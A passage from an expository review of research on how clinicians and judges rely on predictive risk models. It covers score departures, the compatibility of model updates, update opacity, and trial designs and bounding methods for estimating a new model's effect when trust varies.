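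### Four reasons to depart from a score

An official may depart from a risk score because she thinks it is inaccurate for a particular group, or because she has information about the person that the model does not use. She may also accept the prediction but weigh the consequences of a mistake differently, or she may be biased for or against the person.

In Albright's formula, the first two reasons change the official's estimate of p, and the third changes M or J. Bias can affect any of these terms, since a judge may overestimate the risk from Black defendants without evidence, or may care less about jailing them. Statistics cannot fully separate bias from other differences in M or J, because someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. For example, Virginia's courts openly treat youth as a reason for leniency, but no court could defend treating race that way.

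Asking judges for their own estimate of the risk, as the chest X-ray study asked radiologists, would show whether they depart from a score because they estimate the risk differently or because they weigh the possible errors differently. If a score implies a 20% risk and a judge gives the same estimate but still sets money bail, she does not doubt the score. If she puts the risk at 35%, she either doubts the score or knows something more about the defendant. Telling judges how accurate the score is for each group should reduce departures that come from a false belief about the group, and leave those based on knowledge of the individual.

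Judges' private information should also show up in what defendants do after release. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and two judges each see 1,000 defendants with the same score. The strict judge releases 400, of whom 12% (48 people) miss court or commit a crime. The lenient judge releases 600, of whom 16% (96 people) do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released, the extra 200 account for the other 48, a rate of 24%. The strict judge was detaining people who were riskier than their score suggested. If she had no useful information beyond the score, the extra 200 would also have had a rate of 12%.

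The same calculation can reveal different standards for Black and white defendants. If 24% of the extra white defendants misbehave but only 14% of the extra Black defendants do, the strict judge is detaining Black defendants at a lower risk. That could result from a false belief about their risk or from less concern about jailing them. Comparing misconduct rates among everyone the judge released would be misleading, because one group may contain more people who are obviously safe.

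The Kentucky study comes closest to isolating one of the four reasons. The law changed the consequences a judge would face for a mistake but not how risk was calculated, so the study is good evidence that those consequences affect reliance on the score. It is weaker evidence about why the effect differed by race. The Wisconsin trial is a better test for private information because it randomised whether the judge saw the score and followed defendants afterwards. The judge did outperform the recommendations, but a judge's decision alone does not show how high she thought the risk was. Researchers could repeat the trial with several judges and, in a random half of the cases, ask for the risk as a percentage before the ruling. Comparing the two halves would help them check whether the question itself changed decisions.

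## A model update that moves the errors

A software update usually changes a model's calculation but leaves the screen looking the same. Kentucky's change to its bail law did the reverse, giving judges new advice based on a score that was calculated as before. Developers update models because accuracy tends to fall as patients and treatments change. The new version may be more accurate overall and still be wrong on cases that the old version got right. If clinicians had learned to follow the model on those cases, their decisions can get worse after the update.

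### Learning where a model fails

An update that moves a model's errors can disrupt what users have learned about them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn about a model's errors, using a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin suggested whether each object was defective. Workers could accept the suggestion or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer.

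Accepting a right suggestion earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The game assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. Workers saw the result after each choice, and they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

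Marvin's errors followed a rule based on visible features. For one worker, it was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter.

Workers generally got closer to the best possible score as they played. They scored higher when one rule covered all the model's errors (such as red squares) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since workers had more possible rules to consider.

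Less consistent errors also made learning harder. In three versions of the game, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and on none of the others. The share of workers who chose the best action rose over time in all three. In a fourth version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of the last result. Accepting a suggestion outside the rule earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four cents in the other versions. A worker who had learned the rule but hated losing 16 cents might still have pressed the button.

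Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn. Clinicians also face a harder task, because real models usually make some errors in every group, as the model in the first worked example did.

### An update halfway through the game

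In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the game again to test updates. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, and a new version with 85% accuracy replaced it after 75 of the 150 objects. For one group of workers, the update removed some errors and added none. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the new version was wrong about some objects that the old one had got right. For a third group, Marvin became more accurate without any change to the rule.

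Workers whose update added new errors scored lower than workers who had no update, even though their version of Marvin was right more often. Updates without new errors raised scores. After an update that added errors, performance settled again once workers had learned the new rule.

An update could add little to a worker's earnings in this game. A worker who always knew when to accept would earn 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 objects, the better model would earn her 15 cents more, but accepting just one new error would cost her 16 cents. The experiment shows that a more accurate model can worsen the combined result of person and model. How often this happens elsewhere depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much the model improves.

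### One hundred cases before and after

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 100% means that the update adds no new errors. The score says nothing about how many old errors the update fixes.

Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user knows which 80 and follows the model on those. She decides the other 20 herself and gets 15 right. A new model is right on 85 of the same 100 cases but wrong on ten of the original 80, so its compatibility score is 70/80, or 87.5%. The table shows the number of right answers if the user doesn't change her habits.

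| | The 80 cases the old model got right | The other 20 cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| New model alone | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| User with the old model | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| User with the new model and old habits | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The user's score falls from 95 right answers to 85, even though the model now gets five more cases right overall. She accepts all ten of the model's new errors, and she gains nothing from the 15 cases it newly gets right, because she still ignores its answers on those. Her loss equals the number of cases the old model got right multiplied by the share of them that the updated model gets wrong (80 × 12.5% = 10).

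If she learned the new boundary exactly, and still got right three-quarters of the cases she decided alone, she would get about 96 of every 100 cases right, just over one more than before the update. If she kept her old habits for the first 100 cases and then switched at once, she would need another 800 cases to make up for the ten right answers she had lost.

A fully compatible update with the same 85% accuracy would be right on all 80 cases the original model got right, plus five others. She would stay at 95 without changing anything, and could still reach 96 later.

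All this assumes she knew the old boundary exactly, which the evidence so far suggests is rare. The next table relaxes that assumption. Each user follows the model on 80 cases and gets three-quarters of the other 20 right, but users differ in how well they choose the 80. The new model's errors are spread evenly among the cases the old model got right, and evenly among those it got wrong.

| User's knowledge of the old boundary | Followed cases on which the old model was right | Right answers with the old model | Right answers with the new model |
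|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80 of 80 | 95 | 85 |
| Partial | 72 of 80 | 87 | 84 |
| None | 64 of 80 | 79 | 83 |

The update does the most harm to users who knew best where the old model went wrong. It helps users who knew nothing about those errors, and anyone who followed the model on every case would gain the full five points. With these numbers, the update does harm only if the old model was right on more than about 86% of the cases the user chose to follow. Many clinicians may know too little about their model's errors to lose much from an update, but they also benefited less from the old model.

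A rough belief about where a model is reliable can still cause harm if the new errors fall inside the group it covers. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a 95% accurate model to predict which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes errors on elderly patients. If elderly patients are 20% of all patients and account for all the new model's errors, it is wrong for one in ten of them, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions.

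### Training a new version to keep the old one's successes

New errors can be common when developers train the new version without regard to the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They used both logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

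| Task and method | AUC, old model | AUC, new model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Unpaid loans, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Unpaid loans, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Deaths in hospital, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Deaths in hospital, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

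The 40% probably has a lot to do with the thresholds the models used to separate yes from no. If the old model was right on 70 of 100 patients, a new model that kept only 28 of those could be right on at most 58, the 28 plus the 30 the old model got wrong. It would make more wrong yes-or-no predictions than the old model, even though its higher AUC means it ranks patients better. The old models were also trained on only 200 examples, so real updates may be more compatible than these.

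To get more compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues changed what the training process tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right

Training normally reduces a loss that grows as predictions get further from the truth. The extra term makes each case that the old model got right count 1 + λ times. With λ = 0, the old model has no effect on training. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as the same error on a case it got wrong. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, but this rewards copying the old model's mistakes too.

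On the three datasets, logistic regression models could generally gain some compatibility with little loss of AUC, but further gains lowered AUC more. A developer could therefore avoid some new errors with little loss, but might have to give up a good part of the update's improvement to avoid them all. These tests involved no users, so they do not show whether the extra compatibility would have been worth the lower AUC to the people who relied on the models.

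### Updating a clinical risk score

Many clinical models have no single threshold. Surgeons may operate at different levels of risk, and an emergency department may admit fewer patients when it is full. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example of two versions of a model that both rank every patient perfectly. The ordinary compatibility score is 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the new version's threshold.

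Rank-based compatibility is an alternative to the ordinary compatibility score. It uses pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the old version's correctly ordered pairs that the new version also orders correctly. In one example with 11 patients and 30 such pairs, the old version orders 26 pairs correctly and the new version 28. The new version gets one of the original 26 wrong, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%. The ordinary compatibility score for the same update is 8/9, or 89%.

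High values are less impressive than they look, because two good rankings must agree on many pairs. The lowest possible value, when the new version is at least as good as the old one, is

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

If the original model has an AUC of 0.80 and the updated model has an AUC of 0.85, rank-based compatibility cannot be lower than 81%. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good value.

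The researchers tested the measure on records of 8,577 intensive-care patients, using the first 48 hours of each stay to predict death in hospital. They trained 150 candidate updates in the ordinary way and selected the one with the best combination of AUC and rank-based compatibility. Over 40 repetitions, the selected update's compatibility averaged 94.7%. Adding a training penalty for newly misordered pairs raised the average to 96.6%, which cut the share of such pairs by about a third. The AUC fell by 0.009, which could be due to chance, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.030.

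The best measure depends on how clinicians use the output. Ötles and colleagues suggest the ordinary score for alerts that fire at a threshold, such as sepsis warnings, and the rank-based one when clinicians compare patients' risks. They did not study clinicians, so this is only a proposal about what users remember. If two versions of a sepsis alert each catch 60% of cases, the new one might catch as few as a third of the patients the old one caught.

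An update to software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries shows why thresholds can matter even for a continuous score. One institution used the software on lung-screening scans, and the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 throughout its system. The vendor had promised "enhanced diagnostic performance", according to AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. The vendor made the change under a US FDA scheme that lets manufacturers plan some updates in advance.

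Radiologists compared the two versions on 110 cases. In patients without stents, the average score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*. Eighteen cases moved from the moderate risk category to the minimal one (scores of 1 to 99), and one moved from severe to minimal. The evidence supported the old version in 58.2% of cases. The radiologists have since stopped relying on the new version.

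If every score had fallen by the same proportion, the patients would have stayed in the same order, and rank-based compatibility would have been 100%. But a physician who starts treatment above a fixed score would have treated fewer patients. Rank-based compatibility can therefore miss changes that affect users who have learned what a particular score means.

### Whether users notice

The radiologists found the problem by comparing both versions on the same scans. A user who sees only the new output has much less information for detecting such a problem. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour.

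Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested silent model changes in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; final version 2025). Online participants searched for matches to eight historical photographs. For each photograph, the system used either a 2017 face-recognition model or its 2021 successor, and participants were not told which. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs kept diaries for two weeks while switching between the two models themselves. They found that people had difficulty noticing model changes, and that users developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. The changes also affected how people worked and how well they did.

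People can misjudge an update even when they know about it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the researchers offered a new version of the agent and warned that it might be worse. Most participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep.

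When the new version was worse on average over 18 different boards, participants chose correctly only 42.0% of the time if they had watched both versions play on the board they had just corrected. They chose correctly 72.7% of the time if they had watched a board on which the two versions' scores differed most. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but it was little help in judging performance on others. Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking users which they prefer would not have revealed this difference.

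A hospital could do something similar by running both versions on past patients whose outcomes are known and showing clinicians the cases where the versions disagree, with the right answers. In the example of 100 cases, that would reveal the ten new errors and the 15 corrections. A single striking case would not be enough, because clinicians need to see what the patients affected by the new errors have in common. Outcomes that depended on treatment could mislead the hospital in the ways described for sepsis alerts.

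The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British radiology departments, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, includes an appendix on software updates. A draft from the College asks departments to record the AI's current version and the year it came into use, and to check whether staff rely on the AI too much or disregard it. A department that also recorded the exact date of each update could compare how often radiologists accepted the AI's findings before and after. If the error rate for one kind of scan had risen but acceptance had not changed, radiologists would probably still be judging the AI by where the old version was reliable.

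No study found so far measures clinicians' decisions before and after a silent update. Compatibility scores cannot fill this gap because they compare two models and include no data on the people who use them. Estimating an update's effect on patients also requires knowing how far clinicians would follow the new version.

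## The same prediction from a more trusted and a less trusted model

A randomised trial captures both a model's accuracy and how far clinicians follow it, but only for the version tested. The developer may have released another version by the time the results appear, and a new trial after every update would take too long and cost too much. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops an alternative for models that keep learning, which compares patients just above and just below the model's threshold. Another option is to reuse the old trial's results for patients for whom the old and new versions give the same prediction.

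Suppose both versions flag the same patient as high-risk, and her doctor sees the same message either way. Her outcome can still depend on which version raised the flag, because a doctor who trusts one version more may act on its flag and ignore the other's.

### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BRIDGE, a trial design that reuses data from an older model's trial to test a new model for identifying high-risk patients. Researchers run the new model on the stored data of everyone in the old trial. Patients whom both models flag count towards the new trial, and the researchers recruit new patients mainly to represent those whom only the new model flags.

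Mirai, for example, the successor to ImgOnly DL, estimates the risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Among 130,712 mammograms from one university hospital system, 46.6% of those in Mirai's riskiest 5% were also in ImgOnly DL's riskiest 5%. Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial that gives some high-risk women an extra MRI scan. The trial would need 20,392 women, but it could reuse data on 9,503 women from a completed trial of ImgOnly DL and recruit only the other 10,889, saving about $2.85 million in scans. In five other pairs of models, for breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the overlap ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%.

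The design assumes that patients with the same prediction get the same treatment, whichever model made it. Nercessian and colleagues state this assumption, and their checklist includes comparing how often clinicians overrode the model in each trial. Investigators can complete that comparison only after clinicians have used the new model.

The assumption is reasonable in the MRI trial, because high-risk women are randomly chosen to get a scan and a radiologist's opinion of Mirai hardly matters. But a physician can ignore a sepsis alert, and the skin-disease experiment gives a reason to doubt the assumption when clinicians have that choice. Primary-care physicians in the experiment changed their diagnoses more often with the more accurate of two models, even when both made the same suggestion.

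Suppose, for example, that acting on an alert saves ten of every 100 patients, and that clinicians act on 60% of the old model's alerts but only 40% of the new one's. The old model's alerts then save six patients per 100, and the new one's save four. If half of the new model's alerts are for patients the old model also flagged, a trial that reuses the old results for that half will estimate a benefit of (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 per 100, which is a quarter more than the true benefit of four.

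### Letting performance affect the outcome

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, drop the assumption that the same prediction always has the same effect. They write a patient's outcome as

Y = f(A, X, M, noise)

Y is the outcome, such as survival. A is the model's output for this patient, X is the patient's characteristics, and M is the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy or precision. The noise covers everything else that affects the outcome. M is a proxy for trust, because clinicians who know that a model raises many false alarms may respond less to all its alerts, including the correct ones. Without M, the equation would give a patient the same expected outcome whichever model raised the alert, as Nercessian and colleagues assume.

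Chen and Oberst also give a less obvious reason for including M. Clinicians would soon stop responding to a system that flagged every patient, so its results would be a poor guide to a model with few false alarms. Leaving out M would imply that a single trial, with alerts for every patient at some hospitals and none at others, could settle the value of every possible alerting model. Researchers would learn from the trial how each kind of patient does with and without an alert, then add up the results for whichever patients a new model flags.

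A new model's performance will rarely match exactly that of a model in the trial, so the method needs three assumptions. The first, performance monotonicity, is that for a given patient and output, a model with higher M never leads to a worse outcome. The second is that one output is neutral, meaning that the outcome after it does not depend on M. If "no alert" is neutral, researchers can treat the control group as if it had a model that never raises alerts. The third is that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

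These assumptions usually give a range for the new model's effect instead of a single figure. The method works through each kind of patient in turn:

- If the new model raises no alert, the outcomes of similar trial patients without an alert give the answer directly.
- If it raises an alert and a worse-performing trial model did too, the outcomes under that model set a lower limit.
- If a better-performing trial model raised the same alert, the outcomes under that model set an upper limit.
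- If no trial model raised an alert for this kind of patient, the outcome could be anything between the minimum and the maximum.

A higher alert threshold is therefore easier to evaluate than a lower one, because the trial included alerts for every kind of patient who would still get one. Chen and Oberst prove that narrowing these limits requires additional assumptions.

Some of the evidence from clinicians conflicts with the neutral-output assumption. In the experiment on withheld predictions, clinicians missed necessary treatment more often when the model deferred to them than when they had no model, perhaps because they took the deferral message as reassurance. If ward staff also take a missing alert as reassurance, a control group without a model will do better than similar patients for whom a model raises no alert. A missing alert would probably reassure staff more if they trusted the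 model, so M could affect these patients too.

### The most accurate model in the simulation

Chen and Oberst tried their method on a simulated disease with four equally common types of patient. The model's accuracy serves as M.

| Patient type | Chance of disease | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.1M |
| X = 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.9 + 0.1M |
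| X = 2 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.1M |
| X = 3 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.1M |

If a model with 42.5% accuracy raises an alert for a patient with X = 1, her chance of survival is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.425 = 0.9425. If a model with 62.5% accuracy raises the same alert, her chance is 0.9625. The difference of two percentage points comes entirely from the second model's better performance.

The simulated trial had a control group and two models, and its purpose was to estimate how two new models would do. The next table gives each model's accuracy and survival, calculated from the formulas above. The last column gives the limits a very large trial would set for the new models.

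| Model | Patients who get an alert | Accuracy | Survival | Limits from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – | 30.0% | – |
| Trial model 1 | X = 1 | 42.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Trial model 2 | X = 2 and 3 | 37.5% | 56.9% | – |
| New model A | X = 1, 2 and 3 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model B | X = 0 and 1 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

Model B is the most accurate, largely because it raises alerts for patients with X = 0, who are the most likely to have the disease. But an alert raises these patients' survival only from 30% to 46%. Chen and Oberst suggest that clinicians may already be watching such obvious cases. Model A misses these patients and raises alerts for the other three types, where an alert raises survival by more than 50 percentage points.

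The trial can show that A is better, although it tested neither new model. Patients with X = 0 get no alert from A, so their survival is 30%, as in the trial. For the other three types, A is more accurate than the trial models that raised the same alerts, so survival must be at least 94.25%, 83.75% and 73.75%. Average survival under A is therefore at least 70.4%, which is above the highest possible figure for B. The limits for B are wide because no trial model raised an alert for patients with X = 0. Their survival under B could be anything from 0% to 100%, which accounts for 25 of the 26 points between B's limits.

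Trust explains little of this result. If M had no effect, survival would be 67.5% with A and 45.0% with B, so the gap would hardly change. The simulation gives a good reason not to choose an update by accuracy alone, but it is weak evidence of how much a model's reputation matters.

### Comparing outcomes where two models agree

A trial with at least two models can test whether its assumptions are false. Among patients for whom both models would give the same output, researchers compare the average outcomes of those whose clinicians used one model with the outcomes of those whose clinicians used the other. If patients do worse with the better-performing model, by more than chance would explain, performance monotonicity is false. Among patients who would get no alert from either model, a difference in either direction means that "no alert" is not neutral. Researchers can also compare a model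 group with the control group in the same way.

For this reason, Chen and Oberst recommend trials that include several models with different levels of performance. Their own simulated trial could not have tested how performance affects the response to an alert, because its two models never flag the same patients. The models give the same output only for patients with X = 0, whom neither flags.

A trial could make this comparison using trial model 1 and model B, since both flag patients with X = 1. Their survival would be 94.25% with one model and 96.25% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 1,800 patients of this type per model, or roughly 14,000 patients of all types in total. Randomising whole hospitals would raise these numbers, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

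Reliance would be easier to measure than survival. If clinicians acted on 60% of one model's alerts and 40% of the other's, about 95 shared alerts per model would be enough to detect the difference with the same power. Each clinician should see alerts from only one model. If a hospital showed alerts from both on one screen without labels, clinicians would form a single opinion of them all. The two models would then appear to have the same effect, even if clinicians would have responded differently to labelled alerts.

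The comparison is also weaker if it mixes right and wrong predictions, because greater trust could help patients whose alerts are right and harm those whose alerts are wrong. The average might show neither effect.

### When greater trust does harm

Performance monotonicity is plausible for a system whose false alarms do not harm the individual patient. It is less plausible for diagnosis, because a clinician who trusts the model more is also more likely to accept its mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students accepted false advice far more often from an assistant they had seen give correct answers than from one they had seen give wrong answers.

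*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that a model with higher M leads to the same outcome or a better one when the prediction is right, and to the same outcome or a worse one when the prediction is wrong.

They also replace overall performance with subgroup performance, because users are likely to learn where a model does well. M then depends on both the model and the patient's characteristics, so the same model can have a high M for adults and a low M for children.

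The model from the first worked example was 95% accurate for 80% of patients and 70% accurate for the rest, or 90% overall. Suppose an update is 98% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, or 90.4% overall, and both versions give a patient in the second group the same correct diagnosis. Chen and Oberst's assumption implies that she does at least as well with the new version, because its overall accuracy is higher. Zhang and colleagues' assumption implies that she does at least as well with the old one, because clinicians had more reason to trust it for patients like her.

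If the shared diagnosis is wrong, both assumptions favour the new version. Under the first, higher overall performance is always an advantage. Under the second, the new version's lower performance in her group protects her, because her clinician is more likely to question the mistake.

### Using right answers to narrow the limits

Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that a patient with a right prediction does at least as well as she would have done with a wrong one, whichever models made them. They call this counterfactual correctness. It helps when a new model gives an output that no trial model gave. Suppose a new model correctly flags sepsis in a kind of patient for whom no trial model raised an alert, and 60% of those patients survived. Chen and Oberst's method would put survival under the new model between 0% and 100%. Under counterfactual correctness, at least 60% should survive,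 because "no alert" was the wrong output for these patients.

The same reasoning sets an upper limit on survival when the new alert is wrong. If 90% of similar patients without sepsis survived with no alert, at most 90% should survive with a false alert.

Researchers can use the assumption only if they know the right answer for the patients in the old trial and the prediction did not change that answer. It therefore suits a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later, such as pneumonia, but not a forecast of something that prompt treatment can prevent, such as deterioration.

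The assumption can fail if clinicians do the opposite of what a model recommends, or if a correct prediction leads to harmful treatment. For example, a screening model may correctly find a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms, and the patient may then have unnecessary surgery. Researchers can check the assumption on cases where two trial models disagreed, by testing whether patients with the wrong prediction did better on average than patients with the right one. Harm to some patients could still go unnoticed if others benefited.

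### Five tests with a simulated judge

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records of 1,891 defendants from the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment. They kept the defendants' characteristics and risk scores, which range from 1 to 6, but simulated the judge's decisions and whether defendants came to court. An alert was right if the defendant would miss court when released without bail.

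The outcome was a score between 0 and 1. A defendant who came to court scored 1 without bail and 0.91 with it. A defendant who missed court scored 0.09 without bail and 0 with it. An unnecessary alert could therefore do harm by making the judge more likely to require bail.

In the first experiment, an earlier trial had compared no alerts with alerts for risk scores above 3. The new model raised alerts for scores above 1, increasing the share of defendants with an alert from 28% to 80%. The table shows where the limits came from. Its numbers combine several counts in the paper, which imply that the new model was less precise than the old one in every age group.

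| New model's output | Old model's output | Defendants | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | 375 | Score without an alert | Score without an alert |
| Right alert | Alert | 242 | Score without an alert | Score with the old alert |
| Right alert | No alert | 287 | Score without an alert | 1 |
| Wrong alert | Alert | 289 | Score with the old alert | Score without an alert |
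| Wrong alert | No alert | 698 | 0 | Score without an alert |

The trust assumption sets one limit in each of the two rows where both models raise an alert. The judge has less reason to trust the new model, so a correct alert from it can do no more good than the same alert from the old model, and a wrong alert can do no more harm. The correctness assumption sets the other limit in both rows. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 698 defendants with a new false alarm, because the trial does not rule out the lowest possible score for them.

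The next table gives the results of all five experiments. Experiments 3, 4 and 5 had no earlier trial, only records of decisions made without any model. In Experiment 5, the researchers also hid the right answer for everyone who had to post bail, since nobody can know whether those defendants would have come to court without posting bail.

| Experiment | New model raises an alert for | Limits | Width | Width with the older method | True score |
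|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores above 1 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 2 | Scores above 3 on a new scale | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| 3 | Scores above 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
| 4 | Scores above 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |
| 5 | Scores above 3, some answers hidden | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.697 |

(Experiments 1 and 4 evaluate the same new model, so their true scores ought to match, and it is unclear why they don't.)

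The limits always contained the true score and were narrower than those of Chen and Oberst's method, but they are still too wide for many decisions. The models in Experiments 3 and 4 have almost the same true score, but the limits allow either to be better by more than 0.1, so a court would need a trial to choose between them.

### How much subgroup reputation contributed

Zhang and colleagues also checked which of their changes had narrowed the limits. In Experiment 1, the older method gave a width of 0.704 whether it used overall performance or separate performance figures for each age group. The new method gave a width of 0.331. They conclude that the improvement came mainly from the correctness assumption rather than from dividing defendants into groups.

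The counts from the five experiments suggest that none of them tests what happens when a new model is better overall but worse for one group, which is the situation that subgroup performance is meant to handle. In Experiments 3 to 5, no earlier model had raised alerts, so the method could not compare anyone's trust in alerts from two models. In Experiments 1 and 2, the old model was more precise than the new one overall and in every age group. Ranking the models by overall precision would therefore have given the same order for every defendant as ranking them by precision within age groups, and so would have set the same limits.

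The simulated judge's trust is also an assumption. When there is an alert, the chance that this judge requires bail follows the formula

log(odds after the alert) = log(odds without it) + M

where M is the model's precision for defendants like this one. Suppose the judge would require bail with a probability of 40%, which is odds of 0.667. If the alert comes from a model with a subgroup precision of 0.9, the odds rise to 0.667 × e^0.9 = 1.64, or a probability of 62%. If the precision is 0.3, they rise to 0.667 × e^0.3 = 0.90, or 47%.

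The 15-point difference is calculated from the formula and was not observed in judges. It is also larger than the differences in the experiments. Overall precision was 0.456 for the old model and 0.349 for the model in Experiment 1. At those values, the same judge would require bail in 51% and 49% of such cases, respectively.

The simulated judge knows the model's precision in each group from the first alert, and never uses an alert as a reason not to require bail. Real users must learn a model's precision from cases, and the clinicians and lay people in earlier experiments often learned it slowly or got it wrong. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the simulation to illustrate the method, not to reproduce how judges behave.

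### When reputation and measured performance differ

Both methods calculate M from data, but clinicians respond to what they believe about a model. The methods still work if M and those beliefs differ somewhat. They do not require a measure of how much clinicians trust each model, as long as clinicians never trust the better-performing model less than the other.

An update that nobody notices satisfies this condition. Clinicians will keep the habits they formed with the old version and respond to the same output in the same way, so the output's effect will not change even if M does. Nercessian and colleagues' simpler assumption would then hold too, at least until clinicians learned that the new version was different. The old trial's results for shared predictions may therefore be a good guide in the first weeks after an update but a worse one later.

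The limits can be wrong if clinicians trust the better model less. This could happen if a more accurate version made a conspicuous error in its first week, or disagreed more often with clinicians who were wrong. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, all three versions of the model were equally accurate, but participants relied most on the version that had agreed with them most. A method that used accuracy as M would have treated the three versions as interchangeable.

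Subgroup performance could also be a poor proxy for trust when the group is rare, because a clinician may need years to see enough of these patients to learn how accurate the model is for them. Until then, the model's overall reputation may predict her response to an alert for such a patient better than its accuracy in that group does. Researchers could test this by recording how often clinicians follow each model's output in each group and checking whether overall or subgroup performance better predicts that rate.

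### Trials that change how far people follow advice

A trial's design can affect how much people rely on a prediction. In the Wisconsin trial, one judge saw the risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore a score she sees in only half of her cases. She might follow the same score more often if she saw it every time.

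Researchers who randomise individual cases usually assume that showing the score for one defendant does not affect the decision about another. That assumption fails if the judge's reliance depends on what she saw in earlier cases. Raji and Liu describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Exposure:** she follows the advice more as the share of her cases that come with it rises.
- **Capacity:** she follows it less as she sees more "high-risk" predictions, because she can respond to only so many.
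- **Low trust:** she follows it less as she sees more errors, provided that she learns the outcomes.

For exposure, a simple version of their formula is

J = b + a × (share of earlier cases with advice)

J is the chance that the judge follows advice that differs from her own decision, b is the starting level of J, and a is how strongly exposure to the advice affects J. In an invented example, b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and always following the advice would raise the share of defendants with cash bail by ten percentage points. If the judge sees advice in half of her cases, J settles at 0.4, and showing the advice raises cash bail by four points. If she sees it in every case, J settles at 0.6, and the effect is six points. A trial that randomises cases would therefore underestimate the effect of introducing the score for everyone.

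Limited capacity has the opposite effect. Suppose J starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.4 times the share of all her cases that come with a high-risk prediction. If half of the predictions are high-risk, J is 0.5 when she sees predictions in half of her cases and 0.4 when she sees them in all of her cases. The trial would then find an effect of five points, but full use would produce only four.

In the low-trust formula, the judge also responds to errors as a share of all her cases, including those without advice, so she trusts the model more in a trial simply because she sees its advice less often. But 15 errors in 50 recommendations are much the same evidence about a model as 30 in 100, so she might well trust it equally in both situations.

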